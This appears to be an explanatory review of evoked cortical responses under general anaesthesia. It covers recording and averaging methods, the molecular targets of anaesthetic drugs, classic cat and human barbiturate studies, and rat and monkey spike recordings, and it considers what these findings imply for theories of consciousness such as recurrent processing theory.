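# Evoked cortical responses under anaesthesia and what they show about consciousness

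## Evoked responses, anaesthesia and the puzzle they pose

An evoked response is a change in brain activity that follows a stimulus at a fixed delay. A flash of light, a click in the ear or a small electric shock at the wrist produces one in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. When researchers measure the change as a voltage, they call it an evoked potential. Neurologists use evoked potentials to check whether the optic nerve conducts normally, and surgical teams use them to monitor the spinal cord during operations.

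General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which a patient lies still through surgery, shows no sign of feeling it and usually remembers nothing afterwards. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008), in *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, noted that evoked responses in the primary sensory cortices, the first cortical areas to receive input from each sense, often stay the same under anaesthesia, as they do in deep sleep and in vegetative patients. A click can therefore evoke a response in an anaesthetised patient's cortex even though the patient seems to experience nothing.

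The neural correlate of consciousness is the smallest set of neural events jointly sufficient for a given conscious state or content. A response that can occur in full without any experience seems a poor candidate. Whether that reasoning holds depends on what the recordings measure, what the drugs do and how we know that the patient is unconscious.

### Finding the response in the noise

The brain's response to a single click is almost invisible in a scalp recording. The electroencephalogram (EEG), the voltage between electrodes on the scalp, fluctuates constantly by ten microvolts or more, while the response to a click may be one microvolt or less. To make the response visible, researchers repeat the stimulus many times, cut out the stretch of recording after each one, line the stretches up on the moment of the stimulus and average them.

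Suppose trial i gives a voltage s(t) + nᵢ(t), where s is the response at time t after the stimulus and nᵢ is the background activity on that trial. Averaging over N trials leaves s unchanged, because it is the same on every trial. The background is as likely to be positive as negative at any given delay, so it tends to cancel. If its standard deviation is σ and the trials are independent, the averaged background has standard deviation σ/√N.

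On a single trial, a 1 µV response in 10 µV of background noise is a tenth the size of the noise. Averaging 400 trials reduces the noise to 10/√400 = 0.5 µV, so the response is then twice the size of the noise. Doubling that ratio takes 1,600 trials in total.

Smaller waves need more repetitions. The international standard for clinical visual recordings sets a minimum of 50 (Šuštar Habjan, Bach and colleagues, 2025, *ISCEV standard for clinical visual evoked potentials (2025 update)*). The tiny waves from the auditory brainstem often need hundreds or thousands, according to *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States*, a 2026 review.

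Averaging treats background activity as additive noise unrelated to the response, and it works cleanly only if the response is the same on each trial. *EEG/MEG Source Imaging*, a methods review, points out that habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition, can violate this condition. Variable timing can too, because a wave that arrives 20 ms early on some trials and 20 ms late on others partly cancels itself out. So when a late wave disappears from the average under a drug, the brain may have stopped producing the wave or may still be producing it at less regular delays.

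### From the scalp to the single cell

Scalp EEG is a blurred signal that mostly reflects the slow voltages arising at synapses, the junctions between neurons. It detects these voltages only when those from many neurons add up. Cortical pyramidal cells lie in parallel, with their long dendrites on one side and their cell bodies on the other, so their currents sum instead of cancelling. Each scalp electrode covers a patch about 2 to 3 cm across (Leng, Teng and colleagues, 2025, *The Modulatory Effects of Anesthetics and Analgesics on Neurophysiological Monitoring*).

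An electrode on the exposed surface of the brain gives a sharper picture than one on the scalp. A fine electrode inside the tissue records the local field potential, the summed voltage of many neurons near its tip. This potential is typically about ten times larger than the scalp signal, according to *Finding synchrony in the desynchronized EEG*, because the currents weaken as they pass through the cortical layers and the skull. The same kind of electrode can also pick up spikes, the impulses by which a neuron sends its output. Outside the cell, a spike measures tens to hundreds of microvolts and lasts less than 2 ms. Researchers filter out the slower voltages and sort the spikes by shape to separate one neuron's spikes, called single-unit activity, from those of its neighbours.

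Field potentials and EEG can give a different picture from spike recordings. They largely reflect synaptic currents, a large share of which come from signals arriving at a cell, while spikes are the signals the cell sends on. A normal-looking evoked potential under anaesthesia is therefore good evidence that input reached the cortex, but weaker evidence about what the cortical neurons then did with it. Recordings from inside the human brain would help, but surgeons place electrodes there only for medical reasons, mostly in people with severe epilepsy.

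### The path of a click and of a flash

The auditory nerve and brainstem produce their waves within 10 ms after a sound. *Auditory Middle Latency Evoked Responses* describes a recording in which the medial geniculate body, the thalamic relay for hearing, responded at about 13.5 ms. A positive wave at about 28 ms comes from the inner end of Heschl's gyrus, a ridge on the upper surface of the temporal lobe that contains the primary auditory cortex. The activity then moves outwards along the ridge. *Functional Topography of Auditory Areas*, which draws on recordings from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients, places the sources of waves at 50 to 80 ms in the ridge's outer part and the neighbouring auditory area.

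Responses take longer to appear outside the auditory areas. *Dynamic Correlations between Intrinsic Connectivity and Extrinsic Connectivity of the Auditory Cortex* reports how soon a burst of noise produced a detectable response at many sites in the human brain. The mean delay was 52 ms in auditory cortex, 105 ms in the inferior frontal gyrus, 104 ms in the inferior parietal lobule and 128 ms beside the hippocampus. The 52 ms figure is an average over scattered electrodes, with a standard deviation of 25 ms, so it does not conflict with a first arrival before 30 ms. The frontal and parietal sites belong to association cortex, which lies outside the sensory areas and combines and uses their output.

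Visual signals take longer to reach the cortex. Photoreceptors in the retina pass them to ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. About half the fibres from each eye cross to the other side of the brain. The fibres on the route to the cortex end in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the visual relay in the thalamus, which sends the signal to layer 4 of the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. *High‐gamma oscillations precede visual steady‐state responses* cites human estimates of about 42 ms for the thalamic relay and 62 ms for V1. In monkeys, whose brains are smaller, the first V1 spikes typically come at 35 ms, a figure that *Greater magnocellular saccadic suppression in high versus low autistic tendency* uses to interpret its human recordings. On the scalp, the two largest waves are a negative one that peaks 60 to 120 ms after a flash and a later positive one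 that peaks within about 150 ms of the flash. For touch, Toleikis, Pace and colleagues (2024) report in *Intraoperative somatosensory evoked potential (SEP) monitoring* that a shock to the wrist gives a cortical peak near 20 ms and a shock to the ankle gives one near 40 ms.

Researchers call the parts of the response that arrive in roughly the first 100 ms its early components, and the rest its late components. The boundary is loose because timing differs between the senses. The signal from a click reaches primary auditory cortex well before 90 ms, while the first large wave from a flash may still be under way at that point.

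The distinction between early and late waves is still useful because signals take time to travel through the cortex. Feedforward signals run from lower to higher areas in the sensory hierarchy, for example from V1 towards association cortex, and feedback signals run from higher areas back to lower ones. The earliest waves must be mostly feedforward because they arrive too soon for signals to have travelled to the frontal lobe and back. Late waves have had time to include feedback, but they can also come from slow activity within one area, and delay alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

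### The drugs

Anaesthetics act mainly on proteins in the membranes of neurons, many of them receptors at synapses. One that comes up often is the GABA-A receptor, which responds to GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, by letting chloride into the cell. This usually makes the cell less likely to fire. Another is the NMDA receptor, which responds to the excitatory transmitter glutamate. Propofol and the volatile gases keep the GABA-A channel open longer, which prolongs each inhibitory signal. Ketamine and xenon block NMDA receptors, which shortens excitatory signals.

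| Drug | Route | Best-known target | Typical effect on the EEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol | Injection | Strengthens GABA-A receptors | Slow waves, with a rhythm near 10 Hz over the forehead |
| Volatile gases (isoflurane, sevoflurane, halothane) | Inhalation | Strengthen GABA-A receptors, among many other actions | Much like propofol |
| Barbiturates (pentobarbital, thiopental) | Injection | Strengthen GABA-A receptors | Slowing, then long flat stretches at high doses |
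| Ketamine | Injection | Blocks NMDA receptors | Fast activity, alternating with slow waves after a large dose |
| Xenon | Inhalation | Blocks NMDA receptors | Slowing |
| Dexmedetomidine | Injection | Activates alpha-2 adrenergic receptors, which reduces noradrenaline release | Resembles non-dreaming sleep; patients rouse easily |

The drugs are less selective than the column of targets suggests. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are "GABAergic" Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, pooled data from 310 laboratory papers on how strongly each drug acts on each protein. They compared the concentrations at which a drug reaches half of its maximum effect, so a lower figure means a more potent action. For propofol, the textbook GABA drug, the figure was 5.4 µM at the most common brain form of the GABA-A receptor, but only 3.1 µM at one type of nicotinic acetylcholine receptor and 4.2 µM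 at HCN1, a channel that helps set how excitable a neuron is. Mice without HCN1 needed a 47% higher dose to reach the same hypnotic endpoint, so the channel contributes to propofol's effect but isn't essential to it. Ketamine and dexmedetomidine matched their usual labels better. Teper, Perz and colleagues (2026), in *Xenon and modern anesthesiology*, treat the NMDA receptor as xenon's dominant target, whereas Kale's group found xenon most potent at AMPA receptors, another type of glutamate receptor.

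Most of these drugs also change the rhythm of cortical firing. At moderate doses, neurons alternate between an active "up" state and a silent "down" state about once a second. At high doses, the EEG is nearly flat for seconds at a time between brief bursts, a pattern called burst suppression. Ketamine is the main exception. The cortex can therefore be in several different states under anaesthesia, and a finding under propofol may not hold under ketamine.

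Drugs that act on synapses have more effect on signals that have crossed more synapses. OpenAnesthesia's *Evoked Potentials*, a teaching summary for anaesthetists, ranks cortical waves as the most vulnerable to anaesthetics, followed by waves from below the cortex and then those from peripheral nerves. Brainstem responses to clicks barely change.

### Measuring depth

The standard unit for inhaled drugs is the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, which Eger and colleagues defined in 1965. One MAC is the concentration in the lungs at which half of subjects no longer move in response to a standard painful stimulus. About 1.2 to 1.3 MAC stops movement in 95% of patients. MAC is useful for comparing gases but is a poor guide to experience. *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram* cites evidence that the immobility comes from depressed motor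 neurons in the spinal cord rather than from a change in awareness. A separate measure, MAC-awake, is the concentration at which people stop responding to spoken commands.

The bispectral index (BIS), in use since 1994, is a score from 0 to 100 that a monitor computes from the EEG of the forehead. Anaesthetists commonly aim for 40 to 60 during surgery. Designers tuned such scores largely to drugs like propofol, which produce slower waves as anaesthesia deepens, and ketamine makes these scores less reliable. In *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, Chauhan and Khan (2026) cite a trial of patients under steady propofol anaesthesia with scores near 40. An injection of 0.5 mg of ketamine per kilogram raised the average score to 63.5, even though the patients had received more anaesthetic.

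Laboratories that work with rats and mice often use the righting reflex. The experimenter turns the animal on its back, and if it fails to turn over, it has lost the reflex. Because the test involves no pain, it measures the sleep-inducing effect of anaesthesia more closely than MAC does. However, *High throughput modular chambers for rapid evaluation of anesthetic sensitivity* points out that a muscle relaxant alone would produce a false positive.

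### Responsiveness, experience and memory

Since the 1840s, doctors have called patients unconscious when they stop responding to commands. Doctors observe this loss of responsiveness and infer unconsciousness from it. Recent work distinguishes several things that the old usage treated as one.

Connected consciousness is experience of the surroundings, such as hearing the surgeon or feeling the table. Disconnected consciousness is experience without awareness of the surroundings. Dreaming is the everyday example, and *Foundations of Human Consciousness* describes its contents as typically internal, with little relation to what reaches the senses. Unconsciousness, as used here, is the absence of any experience. An unconscious person is also unaware of their surroundings, so finding that someone was unaware of the room does not show that they had no experience.

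Alkire and his co-authors point out that anaesthetics also cause profound amnesia at doses well below those that stop people responding, so a patient may experience something and be unable to report it an hour later. They add that near the threshold some drugs block working memory, the short-term holding of information, so a patient might understand an instruction but forget it before acting on it. Experiments in mice support treating amnesia as a separate effect. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, describes mice that lacked one form of the GABA-A receptor. The anaesthetic etomidate sedated them as much as it did normal mice but did not impair their memory.

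Experimenters have to turn these distinctions into measurable criteria. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* reports a trial in 160 healthy men who received propofol, dexmedetomidine, sevoflurane, a form of ketamine or saline. The team counted a man as disconnected if he did not respond to commands, given every two and a half minutes, and reported no awareness of outside events in an interview afterwards. This criterion is careful by the standards of the field, but it relies on behaviour and memory, so a man who had been aware but did not move and later remembered nothing would also have been counted as disconnected.

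### The argument

The case that evoked responses seem to make about consciousness fits in three lines:

1. The cortex of an anaesthetised subject responds to the stimulus.
2. The subject is not conscious of the stimulus, or of anything else.
3. So cortical activity of that kind is not sufficient for consciousness.

*Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* reaches the closely related conclusion that processing in primary sensory cortex is not enough for conscious perception. For this it relies on experiments in awake people with barely detectable stimuli, and researchers dispute every line of evidence.

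It is unclear how much of the evoked response survives anaesthesia. *GABAA Receptor in the Thalamic Specific Relay System*, a study of propofol in rats, reports that earlier findings on primary sensory cortex conflict, though most studies using sedative doses found that responses were preserved. During surgery, propofol and high doses of barbiturates make the cortical response to a nerve shock smaller and later, while ketamine and etomidate make it larger. It is debatable whether a smaller or later response still reflects the same activity.

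The second line rests on behaviour and later report. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in “unconscious” states?*, argue that both can be unreliable and that people sometimes report experiences from states that scientists had classed as unconscious, including general anaesthesia. The weaker claim that the subject was not conscious of this particular click requires less evidence and supports a narrower conclusion.

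The third line depends on what "of that kind" and "sufficient" mean. The activity might be only the first volley into primary sensory cortex, or any cortical firing. And someone who thinks that a certain pattern of activity suffices for an experience may mean that it suffices only when the brain's other systems are working normally, a condition that anaesthesia removes.

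## Nerve shocks and flashes under deep barbiturates

In the 1930s the physiologist Alexander Forbes and his co-workers recorded from the exposed cortex of cats while they shocked the sciatic nerve, the large nerve of the hind leg. Derbyshire, Rempel and colleagues (1936), in *The Effects of Anesthetics on Action Potentials in the Cerebral Cortex of the Cat*, found that a shock could still evoke a clear response when deep anaesthesia had silenced most of the cortex's spontaneous activity. Physiologists did not yet average their recordings to reduce background activity, so the response was easier to see on the nearly flat trace of a deeply anaesthetised cat than among the continuous waves of a lightly anaesthetised one.

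Forbes and Morison (1939), in *Cortical Response to Sensory Stimulation Under Deep Barbiturate Narcosis*, distinguished two responses to a single shock. The primary response appears in the leg area of the sensory cortex roughly 10 ms after the shock. The secondary discharge begins at 30 to 80 ms and covers much more of the cortex. As the dose rises, spontaneous waves disappear first, which leaves the secondary discharge conspicuous. At still higher doses, the secondary discharge disappears too, while the primary response persists.

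The secondary discharge also recovers more slowly than the primary response. In *Refractory phase in cerebral mechanisms*, Forbes, Battista and colleagues (1949) report that when shocks come at more than about five a second, every shock evokes a primary response but only the first evokes a secondary discharge. The secondary discharge needs at least 0.2 seconds of rest before it can occur again. The team compared this to Wedensky inhibition in peripheral nerves. When impulses follow each other closely, each one after the first is weaker than normal because the fibre has not fully recovered, and a partial block in the nerve then stops all but the first. If something similar happens in the brain, the secondary discharge passes through a partial block that the primary response avoids.

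Part of that route probably runs through the reticular formation, a network in the core of the brainstem that helps control arousal. Crighel, Kreindler and Neştianu (1961), in *Potentiation of secondary evoked responses during deep barbiturate sleep*, found that stimulating it in deeply anaesthetised cats enlarged the secondary response to a sciatic shock. Some of the recorded wave comes from outside the cortex. Potassium chloride and GABA, applied to the surface of the posterior cortex, change one part of the secondary discharge there much as they change a primary response. They do not affect another part, which may be a voltage that spreads passively from structures deep in the brain.

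So a deeply anaesthetised cat's cortex does more than register the arrival of a signal. If the cats were unconscious, as everyone assumed, then neither a local response in sensory cortex nor a single brief wave across much of the cortex is sufficient for experience. The second result is more surprising if one expects widespread activity to be conscious, but the secondary discharge is slow and stereotyped and cannot keep up with five stimuli a second, whereas an awake cortex does far more with its input.

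### Responses in patients with a flat EEG

Doctors later took people to similar depths to treat severe head injuries, which can make the brain swell and raise the pressure inside the skull. Large doses of a barbiturate bring the pressure down. Kroiß, Trost and colleagues (1993) followed 20 comatose patients, 17 of them with head injuries, who received thiopental for an average of four days. As the level of the drug in the blood rose, the patients lost their EEG activity and brainstem reflexes, which are the usual signs of how the brain is doing. The team therefore had good reason to measure early auditory and somatosensory responses every day as well.

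Ganes and Lundar (1983), in *The effect of thiopentone on somatosensory evoked responses and EEGs in comatose patients*, recorded the cortical response to nerve shocks in seven comatose patients. They then gave enough additional thiopentone (the British name for thiopental) to suppress all spontaneous EEG, and the response kept its form.

An evoked response can persist when the spontaneous EEG is flat, even though both come mainly from synaptic currents in cortical pyramidal cells. A flat EEG shows that these cells are producing no large, synchronised currents by themselves, but they may still respond when a synchronised volley arrives from the thalamus. A flat background also makes the response easier to record. If the drug lowers the background from 10 µV to 1 µV, averaging four trials instead of 400 is enough to make a 1 µV response twice the size of the noise. Etomidate can also leave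 the response in place. *What can in vivo electrophysiology in animal models tell us about mechanisms of anaesthesia?* (Vahle-Hinz and Detsch, 2002) cites work in which etomidate had no effect on somatosensory potentials, even at concentrations that produced burst suppression.

The seven patients were already comatose before the extra thiopentone, so the comparison was between two unresponsive states. In *Effects of Thiopentone on Median Nerve Somatosensory Evoked Potentials*, Sloan, Kimovec and Serpico (1989) tested 15 surgical patients who were initially awake and had received no sedative. They recorded responses to shocks at the wrist before and after a single injection of 4 mg of thiopentone per kilogram, an ordinary dose for inducing anaesthesia. Electrodes over the upper neck and the sensory cortex let them compare the signal on its way to the cortex with the signal on arrival. The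 cortical waves came slightly later and shrank by varying amounts. These changes are so small that the early waves barely differ between an awake patient and an anaesthetised one, which is part of why surgical teams can monitor these responses during an operation.

Barbiturates affect the later waves of an evoked response much more than the early ones. Sutton, Frewen and colleagues (1982), in *The effects of deep barbiturate coma on multimodality evoked potentials*, tested hearing, touch and vision. The late waves of the visual response vanished at low doses, but one complex, a positive wave followed by a negative one, survived massive doses. The same pattern appears in individual neurons of the somatosensory cortex, where, according to Vahle-Hinz and Detsch, halothane and barbiturates suppress long-latency responses and spare short-latency ones.

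The split between early and late responses is well supported for barbiturates and halothane, but it does not hold for ketamine and so is not a general law of anaesthesia. In rats walking on a treadmill, ketamine abolished every response of the recorded somatosensory neurons to touch and movement, while about a third of the cells fired more than before. An earlier study had instead found larger evoked potentials and stronger single-cell responses under ketamine.

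The late visual waves disappear, as expected if consciousness depends on late cortical activity. But the barbiturate studies cannot test that idea, because none of them recorded when the subject lost consciousness. The cats were already anaesthetised and the brain-injured patients already comatose. Sloan and colleagues did start with awake patients, but they measured only early waves. A late wave that disappears at a low dose might disappear at the same moment as experience, or well before it, while the person could still describe the flash. If it disappeared before, its loss would not be evidence about the loss of consciousness.

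Forbes's group graded breathing, blood pressure and spontaneous cortical waves on a percentage scale and averaged the three into a measure of anaesthetic depth they called the "functional mean". This measure had no behavioural component, and it did not simply follow the dose. After four or five hours of anaesthesia, the animals were more depressed than the amount of drug in their blood could explain, and the group suggested a build-up of carbon dioxide as the reason. Vahle-Hinz and Detsch describe a related problem in many later animal experiments, which used a light dose of anaesthetic as the baseline and then added more. These experiments can show what deeper anaesthesia does but not what happens when anaesthesia begins.

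### Shocks felt without a visible response

In *Dissociation of sensation and evoked responses by a general anesthetic in man*, Clark, Butler and Rosner (1969) reported the reverse result in awake volunteers. They gave seven people low doses of cyclopropane, an explosive anaesthetic gas that hospitals no longer use. The volunteers still felt electric shocks and could grade their strength, but the responses recorded from their scalps shrank, and in three of the seven they vanished.

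This evidence tells us more about experience than anything in the barbiturate studies. The volunteers judged the shocks at the time, so amnesia is not a concern, and grading a shock takes more than a reflex. But it is much weaker evidence about the cortex, because all the recordings came from the scalp. A response can disappear from scalp recordings for at least three reasons while the cortex is still responding.

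The first is its size relative to the noise. Averaging 100 trials with 10 µV of background activity still leaves 1 µV of noise. A response that falls from 3 µV to 0.5 µV will be too small to distinguish from that noise.

Irregular timing can also shrink a wave in the average. If a wave of frequency f keeps its full height on every trial but its delay varies normally with standard deviation τ, averaging multiplies its height by exp(−2π²f²τ²). With a τ of 5 ms, a 10 Hz wave keeps 95% of its height, while a 50 Hz wave keeps only 29%. Early cortical waves are brief, so slightly irregular timing can remove most of an early wave from the average even when the brain still produces it in full.

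The third reason applies even on a single trial. If 10,000 cells each add a voltage v at the same instant, the total is 10,000v. If they add it at random times, so that positive and negative contributions mix, the typical total is about √10,000 × v, or 100v. A drug could therefore reduce the signal a hundredfold by disrupting the cells' timing, without making any cell less active.

A smaller response may carry just as much information. One experiment that Vahle-Hinz and Detsch describe measured how neurons in the primary somatosensory cortex of monkeys responded to a brush moving across the palm at two speeds. Doses of pentobarbital too low to cause anaesthesia made the neurons fire less overall, but they reduced the response to the slower movement more than the response to the faster one, so the two became easier to tell apart. The proposed interpretation was that a low dose of a barbiturate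 might make a touch harder to detect but easier to compare with another. Nobody has shown that cyclopropane works this way, but the monkey results make it less surprising that people could grade shocks while their cortical responses shrank.

The size of the primary response is a poor guide to wakefulness even without a drug. *Arousal effects on evoked activity in a "nonsensory" system* (1963) reports that in unanaesthetised cats with implanted electrodes, the response of primary somatosensory cortex to stimulation of a brainstem relay grew larger as the animals became less alert. The response of motor cortex to stimulation of the cerebellum shrank or disappeared. A researcher recording only from somatosensory cortex might have concluded that the drowsy cats were processing more.

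The cyclopropane result shows that a person can feel a shock without a visible scalp response. The barbiturate results show that an early cortical response is probably not enough for a person to feel one. Neither result settles whether people can feel a shock with no cortical response at all. Testing that would require an electrode inside the cortex of a person who can still report, and each kind of study had either the electrode or the reports, but not both.

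### Is the cortex cut off from the senses?

A signal from the leg reaches the cortex of an anaesthetised cat on time, even at doses that abolish almost everything else. This primary response is hard to reconcile with the idea that anaesthesia comes from the loss of sensory input. Before Forbes began this work, the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer had cut through the midbrain of cats, which separated the forebrain from most of its sensory input. He found in 1935 that the cortex then produced waves like those of sleep or barbiturate anaesthesia, which suggested that sleep, and perhaps anaesthesia, came from the loss of that input.

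French, Verzeano and Magoun (1953), in *A Neural Basis of the Anesthetic State*, offered a narrower version. Sensory signals travel directly to the cortex through the sensory relays of the thalamus, but they also reach the reticular formation, which keeps the cortex aroused. They found that ether and pentobarbital blocked activity on this second route and left the direct one working. Later recordings fit this pattern. Vahle-Hinz and Detsch report that in monkeys, ketamine greatly reduced or abolished the responses of the midbrain reticular formation and the medial thalamus to stimulation of a tooth, but had little effect on the thalamic relay for touch. On this account, the cortex still receives sensory signals but lacks the arousal it needs to use them. The enhanced secondary discharge in Crighel's cats complicates this account because it shows that the reticular formation could still influence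 the cortex under a deep barbiturate when stimulated directly.

Even the direct route does not work quite normally. Vahle-Hinz and Detsch's group recorded from touch neurons in the thalamus of rats while a device bent a whisker and held it there. Under 0.6% isoflurane, a neuron fired throughout the movement and for as long as the whisker stayed bent. Under 1.0%, the same neuron fired only at the start. The cortex would still receive a signal that something had touched the whisker, but not how far or how fast the whisker had moved. When the team applied a drug that blocks GABA-A receptors right beside the neuron, the missing firing returned, so the isoflurane was acting mainly in the thalamus. An evoked potential depends heavily on the synchronised start of a response, so it could look much the same at both concentrations.

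The effect of anaesthesia also depends on the type of signal. Electric shocks to a nerve most easily excite its thickest fibres, which carry touch. In rats, pentobarbital seemed to increase the cortical potential evoked by touch but reduced the one evoked by painful laser heat. The laser response returned last, as the animals woke and began to make coordinated movements. Under isoflurane, much of the suppression of pain signals takes place before they reach the thalamus. The theory that anaesthesia cuts the cortex off from incoming signals may therefore be partly right about pain, although it is wrong about touch.

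These experiments largely could not show what happens after a touch signal reaches the cortex. Forbes's group mapped the spread of the secondary discharge, but most of the patient recordings came from a single site over the sensory area for the stimulus. An electrode there can show that the signal arrived, but not whether other parts of the cortex received it. Later recordings from several areas at once suggest that the failure occurs further along the path. Medical Xpress' *Anesthesia found to block sensation by cutting off communication within the cortex* (2023) describes work on animals under propofol by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sounds and touches still produced activity in the cortex, but the researchers found that communication between cortical areas had broken down.

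## Visual responses in anaesthetised rats and monkeys

The barbiturate studies suggested that early responses survive anaesthesia better than late ones, but they mostly recorded summed voltages and rarely examined how individual neurons behaved in the second after a stimulus. Hudetz, Vizuete and Imas (2009), in *Desflurane Selectively Suppresses Long-latency Cortical Neuronal Response to Flash in the Rat*, recorded spikes at four depths of anaesthesia. They used desflurane, a volatile gas similar to isoflurane. It enters and leaves the body quickly, so an experimenter can move an animal from one steady concentration to the next.

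### Flashes under desflurane

The team inserted a grid of 49 electrodes into the right visual cortex of eight rats and recorded the spikes of 578 single neurons. They flashed a blue light into the left eye 60 times, once every five seconds, at 2, 4, 6 and 8% desflurane. Rats lose the righting reflex between 4% and 6%, so these concentrations covered states from sedation to deep anaesthesia.

At 2%, about three-quarters of the units fired more after a flash. A typical unit fired a burst that peaked at 40 ms, often stopped firing briefly, and then fired at a modestly raised rate from about 150 ms for up to a second. The team counted spikes from 0 to 100 ms as the early response and from 150 to 1,000 ms as the late one, subtracting from each the unit's firing rate in the second before the flash.

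As the anaesthetic concentration rose from 2% to 8%, the size of the early response did not change significantly, and the share of active units that produced one rose from 70% to 92%. The late response shrank by about 60%, and the share of units with one fell from 71% to 60%. Baseline firing dropped by 77%. Irregular timing cannot explain the smaller late response, though it might explain why scalp waves vanished under cyclopropane. The late count covers 850 ms, so a shift of a few milliseconds would hardly change it.

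The loss of the late response is harder to connect with the loss of consciousness. The lowest concentration tested was 2% desflurane, so the experiment had no waking baseline, and the team acknowledged that fewer neurons may respond at 2% than in waking. They had also paralysed and ventilated the rats, so these animals could not have righted themselves at any concentration, and the 4 to 6% threshold came from other rats. The late response also declined gradually as the concentration rose, as one would expect of almost anything an anaesthetic weakens.

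The late response fell to 40% of its original size, but baseline firing fell further, to 23%, so the late response grew by about three-quarters relative to the baseline (0.40/0.23 ≈ 1.7). This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of units. But if the neurons that receive these spikes respond to changes relative to the baseline, they may have lost less of the signal than the 60% drop suggests.

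The early response may survive anaesthesia partly because the flashes came slowly. In most human recordings, anaesthesia weakens the visual evoked potential, which seems to conflict with the rat results. But clinicians usually test patients with flickering light, and Hudetz and colleagues suggest that anaesthetised neurons in the thalamus and cortex cannot keep up with it. They cite a study of patients in which halothane did not reduce the potential when the flashes came once every second or two.

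### Rhythms, bursts and coordination

In 2005 the same group had reported that halothane, isoflurane and desflurane all strengthened the gamma oscillations that a flash evokes in rat visual cortex. Some researchers had proposed these fast rhythms, here roughly 20 to 60 cycles a second, as a signature of conscious perception. If anaesthetics can strengthen them, their presence is poor evidence of experience. Hudetz and Imas also found that under isoflurane a flash could set off a burst of cortical activity much like spontaneous bursts. A deeply anaesthetised cortex can therefore produce a large late response, though this response seems to carry little information about the stimulus.

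The group later recorded the waking baseline that the desflurane experiment had lacked. The experimenters placed six unrestrained rats with implanted electrodes in a chamber and lowered the desflurane in steps from 8% to zero. At 8%, a flash evoked a single wave of firing that ended within 250 ms. The response became more complex as the concentration fell, and was most complex when the rats were awake. But the average firing rate in the first 200 ms hardly changed, from 14.4 spikes a second at 8% desflurane to 13.3 in waking.

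The neurons' coordination did change. The group measured it with a quantity called integration:

I = Σ H(xᵢ) − H(X)

Here H(xᵢ) is the entropy, or unpredictability in bits, of whether neuron i fires in a given millisecond, and H(X) is the entropy of the pattern across all the neurons. If ten neurons each fire half the time, independently, the sum of the H(xᵢ) and H(X) are both 10 bits, so I is zero. If the ten always fire together, you can predict the other nine from any one, so H(X) is 1 bit and I is 9. Integration was higher at 4% and below than at 6% and above, and rats regain the righting reflex between these concentrations. So even when the early response keeps its size, the neurons may no longer fire together as they do when the rat is awake.

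A second measure, complexity, is meant to peak when neurons are neither independent nor all synchronised. It also rose as the rats woke, but it is less convincing. The group replaced the recorded spikes with random ones at the same rates, which removed the interactions between neurons and so should have lowered both measures. Integration fell by 58%, but complexity did not change significantly.

### A signal that separates figure from background

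In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia*, Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse (1998) studied a signal that is much easier to interpret than the late response to a flash. They showed monkeys a textured screen on which the elements of one patch differed from their surroundings in orientation or motion, which makes the patch look like a figure in front of a background.

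A neuron in V1 responds to a small region of the visual field, called its receptive field. The team kept the texture inside the receptive field the same on every trial but moved the figure, so that the field lay sometimes on the figure and sometimes on the background. If only the texture inside the field mattered, the neuron would have fired equally in both cases. In awake monkeys, neurons responded more strongly when the field lay on the figure. Anaesthesia suppressed this difference but did not change the neurons' basic tuning, such as a preference for one orientation.

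According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, V1 neurons in awake monkeys distinguish line orientations about 40 ms after the image appears, the edges of the figure at about 80 ms, and the whole figure at about 120 ms. When experimenters removed visual areas beyond V1, the neurons still distinguished orientations and edges but no longer distinguished the figure from the background. This loss, together with the delay, is good evidence that the figure-background signal depends on feedback from those areas.

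The monkey experiment is better evidence about consciousness than the desflurane experiment because it compared waking with anaesthesia in the same animals. It also controlled the input each neuron received from its own part of the image. But it tested only one drug, isoflurane, and the anaesthetised monkeys could not report whether they saw anything.

### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme later developed recurrent processing theory, which divides the brain's response to an image into two phases. In the first, the feedforward sweep, the signal passes from V1 to the highest visual areas in roughly a tenth of a second, and each neuron responds according to its tuning. This may be enough to detect an edge or even categorise a face, but Lamme regards it as unconscious. In the second phase, higher areas send signals back to lower ones, which respond in turn. This exchange groups separate features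 into objects and, according to the theory, produces visual experience.

The strongest version of the theory holds that recurrent exchange among visual areas is enough for a person to see something, even if they pay no attention to it, cannot report it and never process it in the frontal lobe. Someone who holds this view can accept the argument from evoked responses under anaesthesia, because the activity that survives is the feedforward sweep, and the argument shows only that this sweep is not enough for seeing.

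The theory fits the results described so far. In the monkeys, anaesthesia removed a signal that depends on feedback but spared the tuning that comes with the sweep. In the rats, desflurane reduced the late response, which covers the period when studies of awake people have found activity linked to visual awareness (130 to 280 ms in one study, 270 to 300 ms in others). The Hudetz group had also reported that volatile gases reduced the transfer of information from frontal and parietal cortex to visual cortex at about the concentration at which rats lost consciousness. *Top-down mechanisms of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness* uses these rat results as evidence against the idea that anaesthetics work by blocking incoming signals, an idea that Forbes's work on cats had already made doubtful.

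"Information transfer" in such studies is a statistical measure of how much the past of one signal helps to predict another. If a third region drives both areas and reaches the frontal one first, there can appear to be transfer from front to back even when no signal passes between them. The rat result is therefore suggestive, but weaker evidence than the monkey experiments that removed the source of the feedback.

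### Why late activity is not the same as feedback

The desflurane experiment measured when spikes occurred but could not identify the source of the input that caused them. Hudetz and colleagues interpret the loss of late spikes as a possible sign of lost feedback, but they also discuss other explanations.

The late response may be a general alerting signal. In six of the rats, the team stimulated each eye in turn at 2% desflurane. The early response in the right hemisphere was larger for the left eye (4.7 extra spikes a second) than for the right (3.2), as expected because most fibres from each eye cross to the opposite hemisphere. The late response was almost the same for both eyes (1.8 for the left and 1.9 for the right). This could reflect feedback from areas that combine input from the two eyes, but it could equally reflect a signal that something has happened, regardless of which eye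 was stimulated.

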